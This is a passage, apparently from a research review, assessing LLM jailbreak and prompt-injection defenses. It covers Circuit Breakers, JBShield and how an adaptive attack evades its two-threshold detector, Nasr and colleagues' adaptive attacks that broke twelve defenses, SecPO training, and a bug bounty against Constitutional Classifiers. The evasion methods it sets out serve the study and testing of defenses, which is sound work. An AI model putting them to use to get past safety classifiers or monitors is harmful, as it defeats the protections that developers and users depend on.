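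If the average is taken as the main result, Llama 3 with rerouting and Cygnet both meet the 5% cut-off for a near-perfect claim, and Mistral does not. However, the average is generous to the defenses because it includes the test with no attack and weights every method equally, as if an attacker picked one at random. An attacker who always used PAIR would have succeeded on 7.5% of requests against Llama 3 with rerouting.

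The attacks were "unseen" in that none of them were in the training data. But Zou and colleagues chose the training settings by looking at static attacks on HarmBench's validation requests, so the attacks may not have been entirely new to them.

The reported side effects were small. Llama 3's score on a standard test of conversation fell from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. On 500 harmless requests from real users, its refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. These were everyday requests, so they are a weak test of whether the model refuses harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

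### The embedding attack

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers. Typed text can produce only the embeddings of tokens in the model's vocabulary. In an embedding attack, the attacker sets the numbers directly, using the model's weights to calculate which changes make a harmful answer more likely. The resulting input usually doesn't correspond to any possible text. The attack requires white-box access and the ability to bypass the model's text input.

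Zou and colleagues tried an embedding attack themselves and reported success on 15.7% of requests for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama 3. In July 2024 two outside researchers, Schwinn and Geisler, reached 100% on both released models. Derya and Sunar (2026) describe this result in *Revisiting JBShield* and note that it took only three modifications to the original attack. The attackers had the same access in both tests, so the original figures were low because the attack was weak, and they are little evidence of how well the defense works. Both figures were already above 5%, so the re-test did not by itself refute the near-perfect claim, which rests mostly on text attacks.

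Nobody can carry out an embedding attack on a hosted model that accepts only text. Searching over continuous numbers is also much easier than searching over words, so a 100% success rate with embeddings does not mean that a successful text attack exists for every request. Even for a downloaded model, the attack may add little practical danger, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

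But Zou and colleagues gave the test a larger role than this objection implies. In their introduction, they present embedding attacks as "proxies for worst-case assumptions about attacker capabilities", and a low success rate there would suggest a wide margin of safety against weaker attackers. They also describe the method as removing a model's ability to produce harmful outputs rather than patching particular weaknesses. An embedding attack changes only the input, not the weights, so if it can still draw out harmful answers, the model still has that ability. The July result is therefore evidence against their account of how the defense works, but it does not change the success rates for text attacks.

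The closest Zou and colleagues come to an answer is a remark in their original paper, which calls the embedding attack "an unrealistically strong threat model". The version they presented at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference, repeats the remark and still gives 15.7% and 9.6% in its main table.

### Human attackers over several messages

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers from Scale AI attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a text-only chat interface. The testers could not see weights, activations or output probabilities, or write the beginning of the model's answer. They could send as many messages as they liked and choose among three randomness settings for the answers.

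For each of 240 HarmBench requests, one tester had up to 30 minutes to find a jailbreak. If the result was only a partial success, a second tester started from scratch with another 30 minutes, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. A success counted only if the tester, a human reviewer and finally GPT-4o all accepted it. GPT-4o rejected about 12% of the Circuit Breakers jailbreaks that reviewers had approved, so the published rate is probably somewhat low.

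Two of the other defenses are also trained into the model. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations during training and teaches it to behave safely anyway. DeRTa teaches the model to refuse partway through an answer as well as at the start. The table gives success rates as a percentage of requests.

| Defense | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers |
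|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers (rerouting) | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DeRTa | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| Cygnet | 0.0 (original paper) | not tested | 70.4 |

Li and colleagues tested Cygnet through Gray Swan's hosted service, with the company's permission, between July 27 and August 7, 2024. The public chat page ended a conversation when the circuit breaker activated, but the API let it continue. The 70.4% success rate counts only successes that came before any activation. Including later successes, the rate was 77.5%.

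The Cygnet result largely answers the objection about hosted models, because people with only a text box and half an hour per request got harmful answers most of the time, and a successful attack took 16.5 minutes on average. The result also shows that automated attacks can rank defenses misleadingly. Cygnet had done better than plain rerouting on every attack that Zou and colleagues report, except for a few on which both scored zero, yet human testers broke Cygnet more often. However, Li and colleagues may have used a different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) from the one in the original Cygnet tests, so the two systems may not have been tested under identical conditions.

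The study doesn't report how often human testers succeeded against Llama 3 without a defense. This is a large gap because the results show how much risk remained with each defense but not how much the defense removed. If the same testers would have succeeded on 95% of requests without a defense, rerouting stopped nearly half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. If they would have succeeded on 55%, it stopped almost none.

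Li and colleagues also warn against directly comparing the human and automated columns. The automated attacks sent a single message, and some used the model's weights. Human testing cost orders of magnitude more, and the testers' skills varied. A real attacker might be more dangerous than the testers, since someone who wants one particular answer can work on it for far more than 30 minutes.

The sharpest dispute is whether the original claim covers the human test at all. Zou and colleagues say in their conclusion that they focus on single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message. Li and colleagues found that 91.62% of the successful attacks across the four defenses took more than one turn. If the other 8.38% were spread evenly over the defenses, single messages would have succeeded on only about 4% of requests against Circuit Breakers and 6% against Cygnet. This estimate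 is rough because the testers had no reason to finish in one message, but it is compatible with the low rates in the original paper.

That paper's abstract doesn't state this limit and describes protection "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". Users of a chat service can always send a second message, so a claim that covers only the first leaves out most of a hosted chat model's normal use. The 2024 results from human testers are best read as narrowing the near-perfect claim to single messages. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported a 100% attack success rate against Circuit Breakers.

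Testers' comments also cast doubt on how little the defense affects harmless users. One reported that ordinary medical questions could end in gibberish when the answer mentioned disease. Several said that once the gibberish began, they had to start again or return to an earlier point in the conversation. These are impressions from people trying to break the model, not a measured false refusal rate, but they suggest that the defense reacted partly to subject matter, which everyday requests would rarely reveal.

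The human test was independent. Li and colleagues showed their results to the defenses' developers before publication, and they thank several people for assistance and feedback, including Zou, Phan and Hendrycks, who co-developed Circuit Breakers.

The same study also tested RMU, a method that aims to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model and from which Zou and colleagues developed rerouting. This test was not independent, because two of the study's authors, Nathaniel Li and Summer Yue, had helped develop RMU. Testers recovered the knowledge for 51.2% of 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for six automated attacks combined. The result is more credible because it counts against the two authors' earlier work, but the exact rate is uncertain with so few questions.

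### R2D2 and training against known attacks

Circuit Breakers was partly a response to adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks against a model during training and teach the model to refuse them. The paper's comparison model was R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues released with HarmBench in early 2024. R2D2 has 7 billion parameters and was trained to resist GCG.

R2D2's protection was largely specific to GCG, the attack it had trained against. HarmBench, which introduced R2D2, reports that GCG succeeded on 6% of requests, so the defense narrowly misses the 5% cut-off even on that attack. PAIR and TAP, related automated attacks that use readable text, succeeded on 48% and 61%.

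In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) later tailored an attack to R2D2 that succeeded on all 50 harmful requests they tested. The version they had used on several other models succeeded on only 12%. They had R2D2's weights, but their search used only the probabilities the model assigned to its output. The search ran for up to 10,000 steps per attempt, with up to ten restarts. GPT-4 judged the answers, and only a score of 10 out of 10 counted as a success.

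The 61% and 100% figures are only roughly comparable, because HarmBench used different requests and a different judge. The difference between 12% and 100% is more informative, since Andriushchenko and colleagues measured both on the same requests with the same judge. Anyone who had tried only their standard attack would have concluded that R2D2 was fairly robust. Nobody had claimed that R2D2 was nearly perfect against attacks in general, however, so the result does not overturn such a claim.

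Zou and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested R2D2 for comparison. GCG succeeded on 7.8% of requests, PAIR on 59.9% and TAP-T on 68.7%. R2D2 also refused 10.6% of harmless requests, three times the rate for Mistral with rerouting. The test was not independent, because Zou, Phan and Hendrycks had also worked on HarmBench.

### Reading activations instead of changing them

Zou and colleagues also tried monitoring activations without altering them. They used small classifiers, called probes, to check the activations for each token of an answer and stop the model if any looked harmful. Across five tests on Llama 3, the average attack success rate was 32.6% without a defense, 6.8% with the better of two probes and 3.1% with rerouting. The attackers did not know about the probes, so this was not an adaptive test.

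JBShield is a more elaborate defense of this kind. Its authors ran an adaptive test using modified versions of GCG and reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar of Worcester Polytechnic Institute re-tested it in May 2026.

JBShield looks for two signals in a prompt. To set up the first, the developer compares the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts and finds the direction in which they differ most, called the toxic direction. A comparison between jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts gives the second, the jailbreak direction. For each new prompt, the detector calculates how closely the activations line up with each direction, which gives two scores, *s*ₜ and *s*ⱼ. It flags the prompt only if

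*s*ₜ ≥ *T*ₜ and *s*ⱼ ≥ *T*ⱼ,

where *T*ₜ and *T*ⱼ are thresholds set in advance. Requiring both signals makes sense for avoiding false alarms. A strangely worded but harmless prompt might raise only the jailbreak score, and a plain harmful request might raise only the toxic score, in which case the model's own training can handle it.

The same rule makes evasion easier, because an attacker needs to keep only one of the two scores below its threshold. Derya and Sunar built an automated attack to exploit this weakness. Their attacker had white-box access to the model, knew JBShield's directions and thresholds, and could search for up to 600 steps on each of 100 HarmBench requests. In the strongest of their main settings, one score exceeded its threshold for every attack string but the other never did, so the detector flagged nothing. The attack evaded the detector and produced a harmful answer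 in 53.4% of cases.

JBShield also has a mitigation stage, which strengthens the toxic signal and weakens the jailbreak signal in the activations so that the model is more likely to refuse. With this stage, the success rate fell to 30.7%. Derya and Sunar describe the two adjustments as independent. If so, a prompt that raises only one signal can still trigger one of them, which may be why the mitigation helped even when the detector had failed.

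These percentages cover only the 88 of 100 requests for which the search produced a candidate string, so the attack worked on about 47 requests against the detector and 27 against the mitigation. Derya and Sunar also set up JBShield again with different numbers of example prompts. The attack's success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1% against the detector and from 26.4% to 38.0% against the mitigation, so the failure did not depend on one unlucky choice of threshold.

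The contrast with 0% is striking because both teams tested the same model with adaptive attacks derived from GCG. Derya and Sunar could not compare the attacks in detail because the JBShield team had not fully described its attack or released the code. In Derya and Sunar's own experiments, success depended heavily on the attack's design. An attack that targeted only the model's refusals succeeded in at most 6.1% of cases, while one that targeted only the detector reached 50%. The re-test therefore overturns JBShield's near-perfect claim for this model and this kind of attacker. It does not show how JBShield would fare against users who see only text and so could not run this search on the model directly.

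### RTV, the proposed replacement

Derya and Sunar used what they had learned to design a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It relies on other researchers' finding that a model's tendency to refuse depends largely on a single direction in its activations. RTV measures how closely the activations align with this direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens of the prompt. This gives a fingerprint *f* of 15 numbers.

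The developer calculates the fingerprints of known harmless prompts and of plain harmful ones. For each group, RTV stores the average μ and a table Σ describing how the 15 numbers vary together. The distance of a new prompt from a group is

*d* = √((*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ)),

which counts a deviation as larger if that combination of numbers rarely varies within the group. RTV flags a prompt if it is far from both groups. The setup requires no examples of jailbreaks, and the threshold aims to flag about 5% of normal prompts.

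Derya and Sunar tested RTV on 164 strings from their attack on JBShield, and it detected all of them. They then tried two adaptive attacks on RTV itself, assuming an attacker who knew every detail of it. The better one succeeded on 7 of 100 requests. They say the rate was low because the attacker's two aims conflict. An attack has to weaken the model's refusal signal to get an answer, but it has to keep all 15 of RTV's measurements close to those of an ordinary prompt to avoid detection.

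The 7% rate is above the cut-off for a near-perfect claim, and with only 100 requests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. Derya and Sunar stress that the attack on RTV took 13 times as many steps as the one on JBShield, but the JBShield attack was unusually quick, averaging about 40 steps. The RTV attack averaged 515, close to the 500-step GCG run that Nasr and colleagues describe as common. Most attempts used all 600 steps allowed. Successful attempts averaged only 181 steps, so allowing more might not have helped much, but a differently designed search might have.

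Attacks in readable text appear to be a bigger problem. RTV detected only 58% of prompts from PAIR and 72% from AutoDAN, although none were designed to evade it. JBShield detected 77% and 97%, respectively, but had the advantage of seeing examples of each kind of attack. The model may still refuse a prompt that a detector misses, but the 7% applies only to optimized strings added to a request, and fluent jailbreaks may succeed more often.

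Like JBShield's 0%, this figure comes from the people who built the defense. Derya and Sunar describe their attack in much more detail, which makes the result easier to check, but they had not yet released their code in May 2026. They tested RTV only on Llama 3 8B and left embedding attacks for future work. They acknowledge that other researchers had already used such attacks to defeat detectors that apply the same distance measure to raw activations.

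## The 2025 test of twelve defenses

Derya and Sunar attacked one detector with a method they had built for it. Nasr and colleagues had already taken a similar approach to twelve defenses in a paper they released in October 2025. The 14 researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and several other organizations. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

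The defenses belong to four families: defensive prompts, training on known attacks, detectors, and checks that depend on a secret. Nasr and colleagues chose a benchmark to suit each defense. They tested RPO and Circuit Breakers on harmful requests from HarmBench, StruQ on a set of ordinary instructions, Data Sentinel on OpenPromptInjection, and the other eight on AgentDojo, which simulates office, messaging and travel software.

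The study tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks. It tested the other ten defenses against prompt injections, which are meant to make the model do a different task or misuse a tool. Those ten included some detectors that had been trained on jailbreaks.

The team deliberately left out "plan-then-execute" defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so planted text can't add an action to the plan. Nasr and colleagues explain that their attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such systems suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can choose its next action. Five team members had helped develop CaMeL, so their test of it would not have been independent. The omission is reasonable, but it means the twelve are not a random sample of published defenses.

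### How the defenses work

Three of the defenses only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, for example by putting a special character between the words, and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked passage. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the user's request is the last instruction in the prompt. Robust prompt optimization (RPO) adds a fixed string to every prompt. Its developers found the string with an automated search much like GCG's, but they searched for text that keeps a model refusing under attack.

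Three more defenses change the model's weights. Circuit Breakers disrupts the activations that lead to harmful answers. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any in the data it is working on. The software puts untrusted data in a separate type of message, and text inside the data can't close that message or open a new one.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, describe how MetaSecAlign teaches this. The developers take an ordinary request with some accompanying data and plant a second, unrelated request in the data. Call the resulting input *x*′. The desired answer, *y*₊, responds to the user, and the undesired one, *y*₋, responds to the planted request. Training then minimizes

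−log σ(β log [π(*y*₊ | *x*′) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*′)] − β log [π(*y*₋ | *x*′) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*′)]),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gives to it, β is a constant and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). The quantity falls as the desired answer gains probability and the undesired one loses it. Dividing by π₀ keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behavior, which protects its usefulness. Chen and colleagues later concluded that this also limited its security.

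The four detectors screen data before it reaches the model. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. They differ mainly in size and training data. Model Armor is a commercial service from Google with an unpublished design.

Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel tells a second model to repeat a secret word and ignore the suspect data that follows. The data passes only if the model repeats the word, because a failure presumably means the data diverted it. The developers trained this second model against attacks they optimized to get past it.

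MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a neutral request to summarize the tools' output. An agent asked only to summarize emails has no reason to send one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the instruction as coming from the data and blocks the call.

### The attackers and their budgets

Nasr and colleagues used three kinds of automated attack and a human contest. They ran GCG, a gradient attack that required the model's weights, only on RPO.

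The attacks on RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel used reinforcement learning, in which a second language model learns by trial and error to write better attacks. For every request, this model had 32 sessions of five attempts each. It also received the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense. Its feedback included the probabilities that the defended model gave to the words the attacker wanted. For Data Sentinel, the feedback also included the probability of the secret word, which an outsider could not normally observe.

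On AgentDojo, an automated search tried up to 800 injections in each of 80 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, proposed the injections and revised them based on earlier results. The attacker received the agent's output and, when a detector was in place, the detector's verdict and confidence score.

The team checked successes by hand because an automated attacker learns to do whatever raises its score. In one run against StruQ, the attacker raised its score in a way that had no bearing on how well the defense worked. Programs decided most results in the human contest, sometimes wrongly, and human judges ruled on appeals.

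### Results

The table gives the main results. Percentages are attack success rates per request or scenario, except for Data Sentinel. The AgentDojo rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro unless the table names another model. In those rows, "earlier result" usually means the rate Nasr and colleagues measured with AgentDojo's standard fixed attack, but for MetaSecAlign it is the developers' own figure. The earlier results for RPO, Circuit Breakers and StruQ come from a chart in the study, as Willison (2025) describes it in the personal weblog series *Prompt injection*. The chart's label for these results covers both fixed attacks and weak optimized ones.

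| Defense | Benchmark | Earlier result | Re-test | Attacker | What the attacker saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | HarmBench | 0% | 96% and 98% | Reinforcement learning and gradients | Output probabilities; weights for the gradient attack |
| Circuit Breakers | HarmBench | 8% | 100% | Reinforcement learning | Output probabilities |
| StruQ | Ordinary instructions | 62% | 100% | Reinforcement learning | Output probabilities |
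| MetaSecAlign (Llama 3.3 70B) | AgentDojo | 2% | 96% | Search | Outputs |
| Spotlighting | AgentDojo | 28% | 99% | Search | Outputs |
| Prompt sandwiching | AgentDojo | 21% | 95% | Search | Outputs |
| Protect AI | AgentDojo | 15% | 90% | Search | Outputs, detector's verdict and score |
| PromptGuard | AgentDojo | 26% | 94% | Search | Outputs, detector's verdict and score |
| PIGuard | AgentDojo | 0% | 71% | Search | Outputs, detector's verdict and score |
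| Model Armor | AgentDojo | 28% | 90% | Search | Outputs, detector's verdict and score |
| MELON (Llama 3.3 70B) | AgentDojo | 23% | 76%, or 95% with the design known | Search | Outputs; the full design for the higher figure |
| Data Sentinel | OpenPromptInjection | Almost no attacks missed (original paper) | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task | Reinforcement learning | Output probabilities, including the detector's |

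A few figures differ between parts of the study. The chart shows 99% for RPO's re-test, and it shows 0% for Model Armor's earlier result where the detailed results give 28%. The Model Armor difference matters more because it determines whether the product ever looked nearly perfect in this test. The fixed attack never succeeded against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a better result than on Llama, but the search still reached a success rate of 89%.

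RPO, MetaSecAlign, PIGuard, and MELON on Gemini had looked nearly perfect, with earlier attack success rates of 2% or less, but the new attacks succeeded against them at rates of 71% to 98%. Several other defenses were already weak before the new attacks. Spotlighting and PromptGuard, whatever their developers had measured on other models, barely protected Gemini 2.5 Pro against AgentDojo's fixed attack, which is an easy test. That attack succeeded in 30% of scenarios with no defense, 28% with Spotlighting, and 26% with PromptGuard.

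The 2025 attack on Circuit Breakers succeeded using a single piece of text per attempt, so the defense also fails against single messages, a question the human tests of 2024 had left open. The attacker could see output probabilities, which chat users usually can't, but Zou and colleagues had given some of their own attackers the full weights, which is greater access.

To test Data Sentinel, Nasr and colleagues used two simple tasks, judging whether a text is positive or negative and deciding whether it is spam. They assigned one to the model and tried to make it do the other without alerting the detector. The researchers report that the attack got past the detector every time, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. This accuracy isn't an attack success rate, because the model can mislabel a text even when the attack works and can sometimes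 give the right label by luck.

MELON only partly illustrates Kerckhoffs's principle. An attacker who knows about the second run can plan for it, and knowing the full design raised the attack success rate from 76% to 95%. But the search had reached 76% without that knowledge, by trying injections until some went unnoticed, so keeping the design secret would have blocked only about a fifth of the successful attacks.

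### Comparison with no defense

Nasr and colleagues also ran the search against undefended models, so most of the AgentDojo results have a baseline, which Li and colleagues' human tests lacked. The last column shows the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini completed without an attack.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
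| None | 100% | 75% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 95% | 69% | 100% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 94% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 99% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 61% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 82% | 59% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 95% | 58% |

The results for GPT-5 Mini show how misleading the fixed attack can be. The attack never succeeded against this model, with or without a defense. A developer who added any of these defenses and ran this standard test could therefore have reported a 0% attack success rate, even though the rate was the same without the defense. The search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

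PIGuard gave the most consistent protection, but it nearly halved the number of tasks that Gemini completed. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion just as much and protected far less. PromptGuard gave almost no protection but lowered Gemini's completion rate by only about two percentage points, so Nasr and colleagues' claim that all the detectors substantially harm usefulness is too broad.

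They also say that the prompting defenses offer no improvement over an undefended model. That is true of Gemini and Llama, but Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. A 28-point gap across 80 scenarios is unlikely to be due to chance. They ran the search only once per scenario and found that results varied a lot between runs, so they expect repeated runs to raise the rates for GPT-5 Mini. If so, Spotlighting may mostly have made successful attacks slower to find on that model.

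Some defenses increased the number of queries an attack needed. In scenarios where the search eventually succeeded, the median number of queries for Gemini was 13 with no defense, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. For GPT-5 Mini, it was 58 with no defense and 110 with MELON. All of these medians are far below the 800 queries allowed, and the search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200.

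### The human contest

More than 500 people entered an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. In each challenge, an AgentDojo agent had an ordinary task, and the entrant had to plant text that would make the agent do something else as well. The contest covered ten models or model settings. Entrants didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defense, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Shorter attacks earned more points, so entrants had a reason to keep trying after their first success.

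Human attackers beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios where Nasr and colleagues could compare them directly with the automated search, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69% with its 800 queries.

This comparison is between a crowd and a single run of a program. Up to about 500 people tried each scenario, and the crowd succeeded if any one of them did. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A skilled person and a good automated attack were therefore roughly equal in this test. The crowd did better partly because many people with different ideas could try the same problem.

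The share of individual submissions that worked was much lower. Nasr and colleagues report this rate for five defenses on six models each, alongside the rate for the same task and model without the defense. With a defense, the rate ranged from 0.0% to 43.7%. The rate against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro without extended reasoning was 0.0%. The researchers say someone still beat that challenge. If so, fewer than one submission in 2,000 succeeded.

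In 17 of the 30 comparisons, attacks succeeded more often with the defense than without it. When Protect AI's detector guarded one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the success rate rose from 12.8% to 32.5%. A filter can only block text, so the increases probably occurred because different people submitted different numbers of attempts to the two challenges, or because some reused what had worked in one of them. The rates are therefore a poor measure of how much protection a defense gives. MELON is a partial exception because it lowered the rate on five of the six models, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%, but all of those results come from a single pair of tasks.

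The contest took place entirely on AgentDojo, so it didn't include RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ or Data Sentinel, although Willison says the contestants defeated all the defenses. The evidence that people can break Circuit Breakers comes from Li and colleagues' earlier study.

### Later tests of the same defenses

Other researchers have since attacked several of the same defenses. They agree that adaptive attacks succeed far more often than fixed ones, but many of their success rates are lower than those in the 2025 test.

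*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) broke a smaller version of MetaSecAlign almost every time within ten attempts. It also found that prompt sandwiching, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Data Sentinel each either were easy to break or made the model much less useful. The *PISmith* team includes one of Data Sentinel's developers.

The gap was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). On Qwen3-4B, a small model, adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had all done well against fixed attacks. *ROPE* (2026) presents another adaptive attack on AgentDojo and also reports mostly lower success rates than the 2025 study for the defenses both tested.

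These lower figures are compatible with the higher ones. A success rate depends on both the attack and the defense, so it sets only a minimum for how vulnerable the defense is, and a stronger attack can raise it. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an existing attack used as a baseline broke only 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, even though the paper's main results show that prompt injection remains unsolved. Differences between models may also matter. A small model sometimes fails at the attacker's task, as it does at the user's, because the task is too hard for it.

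*LocalAlign* (2026) reports that simple, unoptimized injections against MetaSecAlign succeeded 1.44% of the time on data similar to its training material, but more than 40% of the time on several unfamiliar datasets, including 45% on questions about scientific papers. This suggests that some low published rates depend on the choice of data as well as the choice of attack. The choice of data probably explains little of MetaSecAlign's failure in 2025, though, because Nasr and colleagues' own fixed attack succeeded in only 5% of AgentDojo scenarios, while their search reached 96% in the same environment.

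### The reply from MetaSecAlign's developers

The most direct reply so far is *SecPO*, published in October 2026. In it, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, who had worked on both StruQ and MetaSecAlign, accept that adaptive attacks succeed against MetaSecAlign more than 95% of the time. Their co-author Chawin Sitawarin had helped develop StruQ and then built the search attack for the 2025 study, so strictly speaking, the 2025 test of StruQ was not fully independent, although any bias would presumably have favored the defense.

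Chen and colleagues blame two features of MetaSecAlign's training. One is that its simulated attacks all followed a fixed template, so the model learned to resist weak attacks. Nasr and colleagues had made the same criticism. They cited earlier work on image classifiers, where training against attacks helped only if developers searched for new ones as the model improved.

The other problem is that π₀ in the training formula measures how the original model responds to *x*′, the input with the planted request. The original model often obeys that request, so training pulls the new model toward the behavior it is supposed to remove.

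Their remedy follows from asking how an ideal model would behave. Given an input with an injection, it should respond exactly as the original model would if the injection weren't there. The developers planted the injection themselves, so they still have the clean input, *x*. They can therefore replace π₀(*y* | *x*′) with π₀(*y* | *x*) in both places:

−log σ(β log [π(*y*₊ | *x*′) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋ | *x*′) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)]).

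For any single example, this pushes the model in the same direction as before but by a different amount. The push is stronger when the planted text had a large effect on the original model, which is when the model most needs to change.

Chen and colleagues combined the new formula with stronger training attacks, which searched through 240 candidate injections for each example. They trained a small Llama model this way, then used the same injections to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B. Afterward, they repeated the 2025 search on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with the same limit of 800 attempts.

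| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | AgentDojo's fixed attack | 2025 search attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| MetaSecAlign's training | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| New training | 0.0% | 8.8% |

All three versions used prompt sandwiching, so even the "original model" had a defense. The middle row repeats the 2025 finding on a new model. MetaSecAlign's training cut the fixed attack's success rate by more than 90%, but the search still broke 63 of the 80 scenarios, compared with 65 without the training. People who helped create the method reported this result, so the test is unlikely to have been careless or hostile.

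The new training reduced the broken scenarios to seven, or 8.8%, which is above the cut-off for a near-perfect claim. With so few scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 17%. On a separate set of tasks, the 2025 search succeeded in 13.3% of cases and TAP, another search attack, in 12.5%. Chen and colleagues had used neither attack in training. The model's scores on ordinary work hardly changed.

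Willison wrote in November 2025 that reliable defenses were unlikely any time soon, given how thoroughly these had been defeated. He preferred to limit what an agent can do, and favored a rule from Meta under which an agent that reads untrusted text should not also have both access to sensitive systems and the power to act or communicate outside them. The new figures are some evidence against his pessimism, since they come from the same search that broke the older defenses. But the figures are the developers' own, and the main tests leave out attackers who have the model's weights. Chen and colleagues justify this omission by saying that gradient attacks produce unreadable text that a perplexity filter can easily catch, but later attacks in fluent text have weakened that argument. They have released the model, training data and code, so other researchers can now attack the defense.

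## Classifier systems around deployed models

Chen and colleagues built their defense into the model's weights and released the weights. A company that offers its model only as a hosted service can instead screen inputs and outputs with classifiers, which outsiders can attack but not inspect. PromptGuard and the other detectors in the 2025 test were small, general-purpose classifiers. The largest developers now run larger systems focused on a few dangerous subjects, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

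Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have an unusually long public record. The name covers several versions, which differ in what they block, which model they guard and how many harmless requests they refuse, so a result for one version may not hold for another.

### How the classifiers work

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category, and software translates them, paraphrases them and rewrites them as known kinds of jailbreak. They then train two other language models on this material to act as classifiers.

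The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier reads the answer while the model is writing it, and can cut it off at any token. After each token it estimates, from the text so far, the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. If σ(*z*ₜ) is the estimate at token *t*, training uses the score

(1 − ω) · σ(*z*ₜ) + ω · max σ(*z*ᵤ), with the maximum taken over every token *u* up to *t*,

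where ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three-quarters of training. Early on, each token counts separately, which keeps the learning stable. By the end the score is the highest estimate so far. That matches how the classifier works in practice, because a company can stop an answer but can't take back words the user has already seen.

### The prototype and its bounty

The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs rewards programs for finding security flaws, to offer up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and counted 183 of those invited as active. Participants received a description of the system's design and ten forbidden CBRN questions, and a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all ten.

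Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs, calibrated against participants' self-reported hours. The "over 3,000" hours in the paper's abstract is therefore a cautious figure from the low end of the range, though they warn that the self-reports may have inflated the whole estimate.

Anthropic scored the attempts by having a language model compare each answer with a list of key facts drawn from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's average score. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's full level of detail, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six, even with all their reports combined.

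One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed on everything. Anthropic traced this to a programming error that let the model write up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer, and did not count the result against the classifiers. Excluding it is fair when judging the classifiers themselves, but a real attacker would still have obtained the answers.

Other high scores were less alarming than they looked. The best reports mostly exploited the judge, either with innocuous-sounding versions of the questions or with answers long enough to touch on many of the listed facts. The questions also varied in difficulty, with only four reports passing the half-detail bar on the hardest and more than 30 on the easiest, so a different set of ten questions could have changed the result.

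The finding of no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours came from a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That refusal rate was too high for a commercial product.

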